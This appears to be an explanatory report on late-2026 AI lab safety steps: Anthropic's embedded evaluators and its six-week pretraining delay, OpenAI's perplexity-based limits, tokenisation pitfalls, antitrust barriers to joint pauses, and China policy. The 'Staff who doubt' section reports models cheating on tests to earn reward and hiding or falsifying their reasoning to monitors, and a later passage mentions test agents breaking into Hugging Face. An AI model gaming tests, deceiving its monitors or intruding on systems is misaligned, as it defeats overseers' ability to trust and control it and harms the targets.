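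The evaluators come from independent organizations such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They get "employee-like access" to Anthropic, check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They had started work by the end of November. The arrangement takes Anthropic little time, but it lets outsiders see things a company would normally hide. The White House has advocated similar steps across the industry, in an agreement with the labs called the Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI's two November essays on limiting AI development don't propose any outside checks, according to The Rupture Brief.

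On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development teams to safety work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

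*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week pause "very substantial" because US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, the pause is nearly half the gap between American labs, but only 12% to 23% of the lead over China. If CA23 is right that Anthropic is heading for a lead of less than a month, the pause is longer than the whole lead. Anthropic would not have paused if it believed every delay was itself a risk.

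The six-week delay looks small compared with what Amodei thinks would help. In September he wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is 6% to 12% of that. The 100 employees who changed jobs are also a small share of the company. Trask's estimate implies that Anthropic had about 5,400 staff in July, so the 100 were roughly 2% of all staff, or 4% of the technical staff if half the company is technical.

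Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research into more capable models. Even a short default delay may matter, because an engineer who wants more time for testing doesn't have to risk looking timid by asking for it. However, the rule is an experiment, and it doesn't restrict when Anthropic can sell the model.

### Was the delay real?

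Under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. This version of the computing-power explanation is plausible, because the delay applies only to pretraining, not to all of Anthropic's research and development (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026)). The company could have kept using its chips for other work. But an ordinary gap between training runs wouldn't require moving more than 100 people to safety work. The embedded evaluators could probably settle the question by checking the original schedule.

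Fear of liability is a poor explanation here, since a model that doesn't exist yet can't harm anyone. Amodei also argues that obeying AI laws should not protect companies from lawsuits, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with. A company that was mainly afraid of being sued would want that protection. (Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden some state laws, so its lobbying has not always been as strict as his essays.)

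Publicity was part of the purpose. Amodei calls the company's measures "a demonstration of our belief" in the principles he wants Congress to adopt. The measures can still be sincere, because a race to the top works only if others notice what the leading company does.

The timing relative to Anthropic's stock market debut is ambiguous. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81 billion. The essay appeared eleven days later. Amodei would have done better to announce the delay before the sale if he wanted to impress investors with Anthropic's caution, but he had a reason to wait if he feared they would dislike it. Whatever his motive, the money raised makes a six-week delay easier to afford.

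It is harder to rule out that Anthropic delayed because it was comfortably ahead. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, suspects that American labs worry less about China now that they have made distillation harder. He adds that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. If so, Anthropic's delay may have lost it little ground to its closest rival. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can also take more safety precautions when it is further ahead. But a lead only makes caution possible, and Anthropic still had to choose to be cautious. The motive would be much clearer if the company delayed another run while a competitor was ahead.

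It is too early to say whether rivals used the six weeks to gain ground, because the effects should appear in models released in 2027.

### Staff who doubt that release is safe

Six days before Amodei's essay, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Her sources said that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, also teaches it to cheat when cheating scores higher. They also said that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

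Several employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. This was a prediction rather than a report of something executives had done, but it shows that some of the labs' staff did not think caution needed an excuse.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and mentioned the pretraining delay. It also said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

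Some people at the labs want to stop releasing frontier models and use them only inside the company. That would keep the models away from criminals, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a lab's own tests. A lab that kept its best models for its own research might even race faster, because it could still use them while outsiders could no longer see its progress. Withholding a model looks equally cautious to outsiders whether the lab has stopped using it or is using it to develop the next one.

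### OpenAI's training measurements

On 22 November OpenAI published the perplexity figures that Zarkesh called an olive branch. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

To measure perplexity, a lab has a model read a passage and assign a probability, p, to each next token (a word or a fragment of one) before seeing it. For a passage of N tokens:

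loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI uses its own private code as the test passage, so that a model can't have seen it in training. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, and the later models about 47%. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, or a probability of about 50%, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be.

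He proposes that labs agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. Perplexity measures what a lab has achieved, however it got there, whereas a limit on computing power becomes weaker as labs learn to do more with the same chips.

The labs' scores aren't comparable yet, however. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a page of code equally well, with a total loss of 84. If one lab divides the page into 100 tokens and the other into 120, their scores are:

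84 / 100 = 0.84

84 / 120 = 0.70

The second lab seems to have reached Pachocki's danger zone and the first seems far from it, even though neither model is better. Dividing by the number of letters would solve this only if both labs used the same page. A shared test would have to stay secret, because any lab that trained on it would get a misleadingly low score.

The Rupture Brief reports that Anthropic's cofounder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own curve. He objected that a limit on pretraining alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's data support his objection. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the finished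 models improved enormously. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would have held back very little of that progress.

Even so, a rival matched OpenAI's disclosure within twelve days, the clearest case of a race to the top in this record. The rival responded quickly partly because publishing a curve is easier than stopping a training run. Its response also weakens Zarkesh's complaint that Anthropic had dismissed OpenAI's gesture, though it came after critics, including Zarkesh, had publicly asked for more.

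OpenAI had another reason to look responsible, since California had sued it six days earlier. But the figures had commercial value, and rivals can use them whatever OpenAI's motive for publishing them. Publication did not slow OpenAI down, and it committed the company only to proposing a limit.

### Why the labs don't simply agree

Antitrust law is one obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they normally condemn agreements to restrict output without doing so. An agreement to pause AI development could easily look like one of these.

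Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab stops work on a model that fails tests for dangerous capabilities, and other labs stop work on similar models until it is safe to resume. The legal risk depends on how the labs arrange these pauses.

| Arrangement | What happens | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each lab decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Little |
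| Pausing agreement | Labs sign a contract to pause when a model fails | Considerable |
| Shared auditor | Each lab signs separately with one auditor, who tells them all when to pause | Uncertain, because it may work like an agreement between the labs |
| Legal requirement | The law makes the labs pause | None |

Anthropic's six weeks fall in the first row. If Amodei and Altman had agreed by telephone to take the same six weeks off, they might have broken the law. This gives labs a good reason to announce their restraint and hope others follow, which could otherwise look like posturing. Adopting Pachocki's common limits by contract would also be legally risky. Felstead thinks even OpenAI's Charter promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it could become an unlawful agreement once OpenAI acted on it.

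Congress could remove the antitrust obstacle to a joint pause by requiring the pause or exempting it, and no one would have to trust anyone else. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support because of antitrust law. A lab can also use the law as an excuse not to pause. Antitrust explains why labs don't sign a joint pause, but it doesn't prevent any of them from pausing alone.

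Labs would also have to verify that their competitors had stopped. A rival could delay one training run and quietly start another under a different name, or report a reassuring loss measured on code that nobody else can see. Outside evaluators at every lab would help a lot. Zarkesh expects difficult judgement calls even then, so each lab would still have to trust the others to try to keep to the spirit of the deal. Mistrust between Anthropic and OpenAI makes that harder.

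The US government objects to a pause mainly because of China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese wouldn't pause, and that if they pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios. The strength of this objection depends on the length of the pause. By Amodei's figures, the United States could pause for six weeks and keep more than three quarters of its lead. A pause of several years would require a deal or some way of slowing China down.

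In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that safety requires several years. He would pause research at once, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. Bessent assumes China would refuse, so his plan would miss a deal if China were willing. Lifland wants to find out, though the United States would lose some of its lead if China refused.

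Amodei rejects a complete stop, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He favours talks with China alongside chip export controls. The White House has made a little progress by taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is much easier to agree on than a pause because neither country has to stop training models or trust that the other has stopped.
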